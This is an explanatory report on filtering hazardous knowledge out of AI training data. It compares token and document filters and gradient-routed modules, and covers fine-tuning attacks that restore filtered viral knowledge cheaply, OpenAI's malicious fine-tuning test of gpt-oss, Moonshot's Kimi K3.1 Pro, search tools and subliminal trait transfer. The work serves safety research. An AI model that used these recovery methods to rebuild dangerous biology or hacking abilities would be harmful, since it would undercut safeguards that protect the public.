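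Rathi and Radford had no corpus with medical tokens already marked, so they made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They applied it to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and found about 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a token already marked. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which made it practical to scan the whole corpus.

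Researchers compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models after removing between 3% and 50% of the tokens from their training data. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. When the two filters did equal damage to the models' predictions of medical text, the token filter did less damage to their predictions of biology text.

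### The compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changes with scale. A raw difference in loss is hard to interpret, so they converted it into compute. They plotted medical loss against training compute for the unfiltered models, then asked how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to do only as well as a given filtered one:

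slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered), where both models have the same medical loss

Suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 4.0 with 10^16 operations and 3.0 with 10^18. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the straight line between those points passes through a loss of about 3.46 at 10^17 operations. If a filtered model trained with 10^20 operations also has a loss of 3.46, its slowdown is 10^20 / 10^17, or 1,000, meaning it needed 1,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered model to reach the same medical loss.

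For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. Rathi and Radford trained every model with the balance of size and data that makes best use of its compute, so model size grows roughly with the square root of compute. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million parameters. No unfiltered model in the series is that small, so the 7,000 figure seems to be an extrapolation and is better read as "thousands" than as a precise number.

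Tests of the finished models support the same conclusion. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. The researchers also asked the models common health questions, with Claude Sonnet 4 grading the answers. Token-filtered models answered correctly at least ten times less often than the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food, while one token-filtered model named bullying and social media.

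Glarou and Jaggi later compared their own method with both kinds of filter. The table shows how much each filter raised the models' loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model. A larger increase is better for medicine and worse for the other subjects.

| Model size | Filter | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 521 million | Documents | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
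| 521 million | Tokens | +2.61 | +0.72 | +0.12 |
| 1.03 billion | Documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| 1.03 billion | Tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |

Token filtering again removed much more medical knowledge, but also more biology. With either filter, the damage to medicine was about three times the damage to biology in the larger model and about three and a half times in the smaller one. Glarou and Jaggi tested only one strength of each filter at each size, so their figures do not contradict the finding that token filtering spares more biology when the medical loss is equal. They do suggest that its advantage lies more in how much it can remove than in sparing related subjects.

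Medicine is also easier to filter than weapons knowledge. It makes up a large share of the corpus, and Rathi and Radford's definition covers everything from symptoms to virology. A developer who removed that much would be close to the broad filtering whose drawbacks Wei thought too great. A filter for weapons knowledge would have to identify a much smaller set of text within virology, with far fewer examples to learn from.

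### Errors in the labels

The best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To test the effect of a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random and trained new models. A small increase in errors sharply reduced the slowdown, although further errors mattered less once the labels were poor.

A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, because a large enough model can still learn the useful subjects from the remaining text. But aggressive filtering lowered performance on every subject in these experiments, so this approach suits developers with extra text and compute. A real classifier's errors may also do more harm than random ones. If it misses one dangerous document in a foreign language, it will probably miss others in that language, leaving the model with related documents to learn from rather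 than unconnected fragments.

Token classifiers worked well even with crude training labels. When Claude labelled only whole sentences or documents, a token classifier trained on those labels filtered almost as well as one trained on token labels. This matters for weapons knowledge because experts have little time to label data and nobody has a ready-made set of relevant autoencoder features. However, the models that supplied the labels were much more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford were training, and a developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

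### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Models trained on little toxic text were worse at recognising it, so a model might also be worse at refusing questions about a subject removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. Loss masking gave results close to the unfiltered model's. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

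Rathi and Radford think the task is easy after token removal because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction doesn't help with toxic language, which consists mostly of ordinary words put to bad use. If they are right, a developer might also struggle to teach a token-filtered model to treat two missing subjects differently, because both would be unfamiliar. Such models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed.

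### Storing a subject in removable weights

Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text in the corpus and controls where the model stores what it learns from that text. In ordinary training, each batch of text produces a gradient, which specifies how much to change each weight and in which direction. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes according to the label on the text, so that knowledge of one subject collects in weights the developer reserved for it. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

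Shilov and colleagues designed a version that tolerates missing labels. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and a small share of the other units in each layer, and sorted the training text into three groups.

| Text | While the model reads it | While the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole network is active | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as wanted | The reserved weights are off | Only the general weights change |
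| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | Any weights can change |

Gradient routing differs most from filtering in how it handles unlabelled documents. If a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as from any other. With gradient routing, the reserved weights already respond strongly to the unwanted subject, so a missed document mostly changes those weights. When the developer deletes them, most of what the model learned from the document is removed too. Researchers call this absorption.

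Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by trying to remove Spanish from small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The leakage shrank as they increased the model size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

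Spanish is easy to tell from English, so the researchers also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared gradient routing with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Gradient routing left the model knowing less biology than either filter did. The model's loss on the neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models, which suggests that it learned chemistry and medicine from those articles without absorbing as much of the biology in them. But training took about 5% or 6% more compute to reach the same general ability.

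*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), was developed by the company AE Studio and collaborators at Anthropic. GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology, the general weights and the virology module work together. The module learns from every batch of virology text, but the general weights learn from only some of them, which was half in the main experiment. This compromise gives up some separation so that the model learns the subject better.

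The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary code. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 configurations. The main results cover the model with no modules, with each one alone, and with all four together. Removing a module impaired the model on that subject about as much as leaving the subject's data out of training would have, and general performance stayed close to normal. Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times as much compute.

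GRAM did better than filtering when some labels were missing. Roland and colleagues scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an unfiltered model's training run needed to reach the same loss. A lower ratio is better on subjects the model isn't meant to know. With labels on only half the data, GRAM's ratio on those subjects was 0.60 and filtering's was 0.85.

Even the better result leaves much of the capability in place, since a ratio of 0.60 amounts to a slowdown of about 1.7 times, compared with 7,000. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because Roland and colleagues calculated theirs over a single model's training instead of across models of many sizes. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is also ordinary scientific English. Still, the contrast shows how much a reported slowdown depends on the subject, the labels and the method of calculation.

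The researchers then repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and both left larger models relatively further behind on the missing subjects. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on virology mainly by learning language in general, which it can do from any text, while a large one improves by learning virology. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and at the largest size GRAM's score on the subject it was meant to keep did not fit the trend, which they attribute to the training settings.

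Later work has applied these ideas to larger models, but only after pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used models of up to 32 billion parameters and routed updates into add-ons to an already trained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. After the researchers moved what they could into new experts and removed those experts, one model still scored 64.3% on the WMDP biology questions. They needed a further clean-up step to remove 30 to 37 points' worth of knowledge from the remaining weights. It looks easier to separate knowledge as a model learns it than to separate it afterwards.

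Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Roland and colleagues did not test how post-training affects the separation, and they measured only how well the models predict text.

### Inferring what the filter removed

Even if a filter removed every document that states a dangerous fact, the rest of the corpus might still imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can assemble a fact from hints spread across its training data. They invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction from each one to known cities. The known cities were all more than 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement was enough to identify the renamed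 city.

The fine-tuned models named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a food typical of the city from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. In other tasks, models learned to define a mathematical function after seeing only examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both.

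The training data for these tasks was far tidier than a pretraining corpus, with about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, all in a similar form. The models still did poorly on some of the harder tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything dangerous.

Newer experiments also found that models are surprisingly bad at combining facts without writing out the steps. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about invented people. A model could correctly name someone's closest friend and give that friend's birth date when asked about each separately, yet fail when asked for the birth date of the person's closest friend. This happened even when the model answered 97% of the single-fact questions correctly. Training on combined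 facts about some people helped with new questions about those people, but never with people whose facts had not been combined in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a similar skill only begins to appear in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, and that larger models may well do better.

These results are less reassuring than they seem, because the models had to answer at once. A model that writes out its reasoning can first recall the friend's name and then the birth date. Current models routinely reason at length before they answer, and they are much better at it than GPT-4 was. The greater risk for a filter is therefore that a model derives a missing step by deliberate reasoning, as an expert would. Rathi and Radford point out that such reasoning would at least give a deployment classifier more text to inspect.

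A model's ability to replace missing text by reasoning should depend on the kind of knowledge. A model that understands how computers manage memory can work out how to exploit a programming error, because ordinary manuals contain the relevant rules. The conditions under which a particular virus grows well must be found by experiment, and a model cannot reliably deduce them if the remaining text omits them. Filtering should therefore work better for biological protocols than for hacking. No experiment described here tests that prediction directly, and Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

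### Two uses of the same knowledge

Roland and colleagues concede that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate the two cleanly with any method. Anthropic calls this a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

GRAM's results do not show otherwise, because its modules separate knowledge by subject, not by use. The cybersecurity module learned from papers on cybersecurity in general, so switching it off removes knowledge that helps defend computers as well as knowledge that helps attack them. Removing virology would likewise remove knowledge that helps develop vaccines. Rathi and Radford's experiments also separated two subjects, medicine and biology, which textbooks and university departments already keep apart. A developer who wants to keep vaccine research but remove research on enhancing viruses has to divide a single literature,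 and often a single paper.

GRAM would let a developer reserve the whole subject for approved users, but deciding who qualifies is as hard as in O'Brien's two-model proposal. Removing one subject also weakens performance in neighbouring fields. Performance in biology fell whenever Glarou and Jaggi removed medicine, and Shilov and colleagues' weak filter made their model worse at chemistry, medicine and earth science even though it removed only articles about biology.

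### The pressure to keep everything

Developers already discard most web text before pretraining, mainly because they consider it low quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether this filtering still helps when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. From a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, they made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the sample. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for many passes.

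Small models did better on filtered text. But once models had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, they did better on the unfiltered sample than on text from any of the five filters. Even adding web pages with the words in random order eventually made a 330-million-parameter model better than one trained on the original sample alone, at least until there was eight times as much scrambled text as other text.

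With larger samples, training on unfiltered text took more compute to outperform training on filtered text. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated to a full archive of 240 trillion tokens and predicted that training on all of it would outperform training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 operations. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

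If the prediction holds, removed text will become harder to replace. A developer who now drops a biology paper can replace it with another good document, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A developer who already uses every available document can only repeat text the model has seen. Looser quality filters would also make safety filtering harder, because the safety filter would have to classify the spam, fragments and badly formatted pages that developers now discard for other reasons.

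However, the experiment does not show that a narrow safety filter is a mistake. The five filters removed at least half of the text because of its language, repetition or style, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the documents because of their subject. Mohri and colleagues also judged the models by how well they predicted general text, and did not measure dangerous knowledge with and without the text that would teach it. A safety filter is meant to make a model worse at one subject, and the developer accepts a small general loss in return.

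Its result on pages with scrambled word order is more worrying for safety filters than its headline result. If a large model can gain something from such pages, it may also gain something from the fragments of a dangerous subject that a filter leaves behind. The gain was in general prediction, so it is unclear whether a model could learn a usable procedure this way. Rathi and Radford raise the related possibility that the benefit of filtering grows with scale up to a point and then shrinks, as very capable models learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

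### An experiment that could settle the question

The pretraining comparisons described here stop at about 7 billion parameters, and most used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A frontier developer could go further by training five models with the same compute and the same amount of text. The first would train on all the data, the second on data with a narrow document filter applied, and the third on data with a token filter aimed at the same material. The fourth would keep all the data but store knowledge of the subject in removable modules. The fifth should train without an equal quantity of randomly chosen harmless science, because otherwise a drop in the filtered models' ability might only reflect having less science in the data. Repeating the comparison at three or more model sizes would show whether the slowdown keeps growing.

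The choice of tests would matter as much as the choice of models. Specialists who did not help build the filter would need to write practical tasks in the dangerous subject, such as planning a procedure or finding out why one failed. Others would write tasks in the fields most likely to suffer from the filtering, including vaccine design, diagnosis and the defence of computer networks. The models should have time to reason in writing, so that the tests can detect any ability to infer the missing knowledge. Running the experiment on both virology and cybersecurity would test whether subjects that depend on experimental facts are easier to remove than those a model can work out by reasoning.

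If the filtered models failed the dangerous tasks and did as well as the unfiltered one on the useful tasks, O'Brien's argument would hold at the scale where Wei doubts it. If the filtered models did worse on both, the dangerous and useful knowledge would be entangled, and the developer would have to choose how much scientific ability to give up. The models might also be unable to state the removed facts when asked directly, yet still complete the dangerous tasks. In that case they would be inferring what the filter took out, and a more accurate classifier would not help.

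## Does a filtered model stay ignorant after fine-tuning or with search tools?

A filter can keep dangerous text out of a model's training data, but the text still exists elsewhere, so someone can fine-tune the model on it or let the model look it up. In the small models that researchers have attacked, someone with suitable data could undo some or all of a filter's effect for about $100 of computing or less.

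### Restoring viral knowledge to protein models

The clearest measurement of this comes from protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Each token is one amino acid, and the model learns to fill in hidden amino acids. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers can filter the training data very precisely because public databases record which organism each protein comes from.

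Earlier researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, on the viral genomes that its developers had left out of its training data. Some dual-use abilities improved, but there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in October 2026, makes this comparison for another family of models, ESM-2. AISI is a government research body that employs several of the paper's researchers.

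They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on 315 billion tokens each. They trained some on nearly all of a public database of about 50 million proteins and others on filtered versions of it. The narrowest filter removed the 0.11% of sequences that came from families of viruses that infect humans. A broader one removed all viral proteins, or 0.88% of the sequences. The broadest also removed similar proteins from other organisms, for a total of 4.8%.

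Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions of other sequences. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the loss on viral sequences by 0.161, about 20 times the largest change in loss on other sequences at any model size.

The effect also grew with scale, as it did in Rathi and Radford's text models. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect correlation. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved by the same amount.

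However, the effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. On the mutation tests, filtering reduced performance on the family that includes influenza by almost nothing. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so they had the most ability to lose there. A developer who checked only the average loss could believe that filtering had worked for a pathogen when it had barely changed the model's performance on it.

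The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences that the filters had removed. They counted an ability as recovered once the model matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the cost of the computing they needed, at their assumed price of $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip.

| Parameters | Cost to recover sequence prediction | Cost to recover mutation prediction |
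|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1.00 to $1.50 | Less than $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Even the recovery that needed the most computing therefore took no more than 20 hours on one chip. The sequence-prediction figures for the two smaller models are for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, recovering the ability to predict proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists took only about a third as much computing. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gain on viral proteins.

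Even fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed restored some of the lost ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations in one set of tests and 33% in another. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one did not catch up. But O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning their filtered text models on Wikipedia did not raise the models' scores.

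The researchers suggest that the rising cost could become a major obstacle for much larger models. A model a hundred times the size of their largest would cost about $8,000 to restore if cost rose in proportion to size, or $800,000 if it rose with the square of size. It is unclear from the measurements which is closer. The cost of recovering sequence prediction rose much faster than size between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but roughly in proportion to size between 650 million and 3 billion. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

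### Why similar spending had different results

Attacking the text models in *Deep Ignorance* cost a similar amount. O'Brien and colleagues report using two Nvidia H200 chips for about 17 hours, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost about $70 to $100 at an assumed $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. The protein researchers read the 17 hours as covering all four fine-tuning runs, so one run would take close to 10 GPU-hours and cost about $50 at their assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour. The number of operations supports their lower estimate of GPU-hours, since training 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, or about 10 hours on one chip at the efficiency they assumed.

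The protein paper says this attack recovered the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one when the attack ended. The table compares the attack with the recovery of sequence prediction in the largest protein model.

| | Protein model | Text model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Fine-tuning steps | 3,000 to 5,000 | About 10,000 |
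| Tokens per step | About 262,000 | About 30,500 |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.25% to 0.42% | 0.06% |
| GPU-hours | 12 to 20 | 10 to 34 |
| Result | Matched the unfiltered model | Remained below the unfiltered model |

The text model withstood at least twice as many training steps as the protein model. But each step for the protein model used more than eight times as many tokens, so the text model was trained on less than half as much data. Whoever runs the training decides how much data goes into each step, and an attacker with more chips can use larger batches and take fewer steps. A claim that a safeguard survived 10,000 steps therefore means little without the number of tokens, the size of the model and the quality of the data.

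The larger amount of training probably explains part of the difference in results. To train on the same share of its pretraining tokens as the protein model, the text model would have needed about 1.4 to 2.3 billion tokens. At the rates above, that would still cost only a few hundred dollars, but finding the text would be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used each paper twice, so they had only about 150 million different tokens. Without more repetition, an attacker would need 9 to 15 times as many papers.

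The protein attack also used data that better matched what the filter had removed. It gave the model every removed viral sequence, while the text attack used a collection of papers that was tiny compared with the 8% of web documents the text filter removed. Much of that text was harmless, so an attacker would not need all of it, but the papers may still have left out useful background.

The tests differed too. The protein models' main test used the same task as their fine-tuning, filling in hidden amino acids. The text models were trained on scientific papers and then tested on exam questions, which require applying information from the papers in a different form. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same share of their missing data and test them at several points, until each matched its unfiltered counterpart or stopped improving.

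### How far the protein results apply to text

Filtering probably causes a selective loss of ability in language models as it does in protein models, since experiments on language models have found the same pattern. The effort needed to recover the lost ability in protein models is a weaker guide to language models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering in protein models as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

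An attacker can download most viral protein sequences, already labelled, from public databases, so the study left out the effort of finding data. O'Brien and colleagues expected finding data to be the main obstacle for text, because somebody has to recognise which papers matter. Proteins in one viral family also resemble each other, so each sequence can help a model predict the rest. A laboratory procedure may depend on details that appear in only a few papers and can't be inferred from one another. In that case, a text model would need more varied data to relearn what was filtered out.

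On the other hand, the protein filter was unusually good. It could use database records to identify viral proteins, whereas a filter for web text has to judge each document's meaning and will miss some that it should remove. Text models can also reason and follow instructions, which gives an attacker more ways to use partial knowledge.

The protein results may also not hold for every biological model. ESM-2 models are relatively poor at viral proteins, so they had less ability to recover than a stronger model would. The researchers trained their models for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the filter's effect was still growing when they stopped. They tested only fine-tuning of all the weights, and think there may be more efficient attacks. Scale, which studied biological models with several universities and research groups, reports that harmful knowledge may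 persist inside filtered models such as Evo 2 and that common techniques can recover it.

The study did find some support for controlling access to data. Removing only certain viral families from the training data made the models worse mainly at those families, and the models did not make up the loss from related ones. Someone who wanted to restore the ability would therefore need data on the missing family. That would be a real barrier if the data were newly collected and kept private, but not if the sequences were already in public databases.

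None of these tests measures how much a model would help someone cause harm. The researchers note that no benchmark yet links scores on protein tasks to biological risk. The $80 covers only restoring the model's performance on a test, and making a weapon would also take knowledge, materials and laboratory work.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can test whether a model can recover filtered knowledge by attacking it before release. In August 2025, OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, whose pretraining data it had filtered for hazardous biology. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects, then compared it with other models.

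For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. The biology test was especially relevant to filtering because it combined further training with access to outside information. O'Brien and colleagues had found that no defence they tried withstood that combination in their own models.

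Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for "High" risk in both subjects. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparisons do not show that the filter worked. The fine-tuned model may have fallen short of o3 because its data lacked biology or because gpt-oss was a weaker model overall. To tell which, we would need an unfiltered gpt-oss given the same malicious fine-tuning. The filter was reportedly ineffective, and in 2025 O'Brien found OpenAI's negative results hard to reconcile with the better ones from *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic.

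The method is still a better basis for a release decision than a test of the unmodified model, because it estimates what users could do with the weights. But the result depends on the attackers' skill and the comparison models. As attack methods improve, people can extract more from a model that is already public.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI applied filtering to a much larger model and a different danger, hacking. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the company had removed cyber-related material from both Kimi K3.1 Pro's training corpus and its reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards). Moonshot said it had kept general coding skills and did not want to release open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

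Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on an in-house benchmark of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. It failed about twice as often as that version, but still did better than its predecessor.

The timing of the filter may explain why its effect was small. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. If Moonshot had not also filtered K3's pretraining data, the new model would have started with any hacking knowledge in K3, and the filter could only have limited what later training added. The case would then be weak evidence of how well a filter works when a developer applies it from the start of pretraining.

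Another possible explanation is that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. General improvement in coding probably makes a model better at exploiting software too, even if it practises no attacks. To tell the two explanations apart, Moonshot would have to filter a model's pretraining data as well and see whether its hacking score fell much further.

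Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page there gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Few people could afford to fine-tune a model that large, although a company or a government could.

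Nobody outside Moonshot had verified its results when it announced them, but AISI published an independent test in December. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well a model can carry out an attack. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

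Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is not the company's most capable model. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and it concluded that this gap had broadly held. K3.1 Pro therefore seems to have met Moonshot's aim of staying behind the frontier. But the abilities of a leading closed model from June were now available without the access controls and monitoring that a closed developer can use.

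AISI's comparison does not measure the filter's effect, because Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro differ in much more than their data. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) could provide a better starting point. British and American government testers assessed K3, the earlier model, with ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Running the same test on both K3 and K3.1 Pro would show how much hacking ability changed between them. But to isolate the filter's effect, the testers would need Moonshot's version without the risk-reduction measures.

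### Search tools and O'Brien's change of mind

A model with search tools can look up information that was filtered out of its training data, without fine-tuning to change its weights. Wei had already argued that better tools would make filtering less useful in closed models. The same weakness may affect biology models that retrieve related proteins while they run, although the protein researchers did not test any such models.

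In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that search would add only limited risk, because a person could use the same search tool without a language model. By autumn 2026, O'Brien no longer found this argument persuasive and thought it had been based too much on the chatbots of the time. O'Brien can program, but still gets a great deal of help from a group of Claude agents that automate experiments day and night. A person with access to the same documents as an agent does not have the agent's speed or persistence.

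This is one researcher's experience, and it applies more directly to hacking than to biology. A coding agent can read documentation, write a program, run it and fix the errors, all on a computer. A biology agent can plan an experiment, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

Ignorance of a subject could still slow such an agent down, but none of the studies described here measured how much slower it remains after hours of unrestricted searching. An experiment could give a filtered agent and an unfiltered one the same tools and time limit, then compare them on long tasks. If their results converged as the time limit increased, the filter would mainly delay the agent.

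O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models, because an attacker can fine-tune the model or put the missing information in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* reported the limitations of filtering, but O'Brien worries that it gave too favourable a picture and, in hindsight, would have emphasised the failures more. Aggressive filtering might work for a time, but O'Brien doesn't expect it to keep working as models become more capable.

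O'Brien thinks a robust safeguard would stop an open-weight model both from learning dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. O'Brien also thinks progress depends on new science rather than larger versions of known techniques, and wants open-weight developers to invest in that science immediately. O'Brien still supports open-weight models, partly because independent safety researchers can study them.

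Some readers doubted that the problem was as serious as O'Brien suggested. One, who had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers, asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. AISI supports O'Brien, reporting that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. But that does not show that the practice is common, and Beam's developers, for example, did not claim to have filtered out dangerous science.

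Another reader argued that companies that advertise filtering usually release weak models to gain a reputation for openness, so their filters hardly matter. O'Brien gave Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample. Its benchmark scores were high, and headlines about reduced hacking ability could make people think the filter had done more than Moonshot's own test showed. The reader replied that the scores exaggerated the model's ability, and expected the weights, which had not yet been released, to be unimportant. AISI's later results make that view hard to defend, at least for hacking.

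Developers could instead train models for narrower purposes. At a parliamentary hearing with AISI in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers need to train models on everything, when the public sector might want them only for specific tasks. A narrow model would have less unrelated knowledge for an attacker to exploit, and its developer could remove far more text without making it worse at its job. But someone could still add knowledge later. The protein models were highly specialised, and researchers could still restore what the filter had removed.

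## Harmful traits that filtered data can still carry or later training can create

A model can acquire a harmful propensity without training on any text that describes it, whereas restoring knowledge that a filter removed requires text about the missing subject. A content filter scores each item by its subject and wording, so it can miss harms that come from which model wrote the text, how the trained model generalises, or the rewards used in later training.

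### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from output unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, and the teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune the student on the rest without the cat prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names cats. A stricter content filter would be hard to design, since the remaining answers contain only numbers and separators.

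Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student whose weights have shifted slightly towards liking cats. The shift affects everything the teacher writes, including numbers. As the student learns to imitate those numbers, its weights tend to move in a similar direction, so it picks up some of the preference. A model with different starting weights stores the preference differently, so the same numbers should not have this effect. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, a liking for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models. A Qwen student named cats in 2.0% of answers before training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher and in 1.2% afterwards.

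Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions in small models. They trained many student models on numbers from teacher models that favoured an animal, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table covers Pythia models with 160 million parameters.
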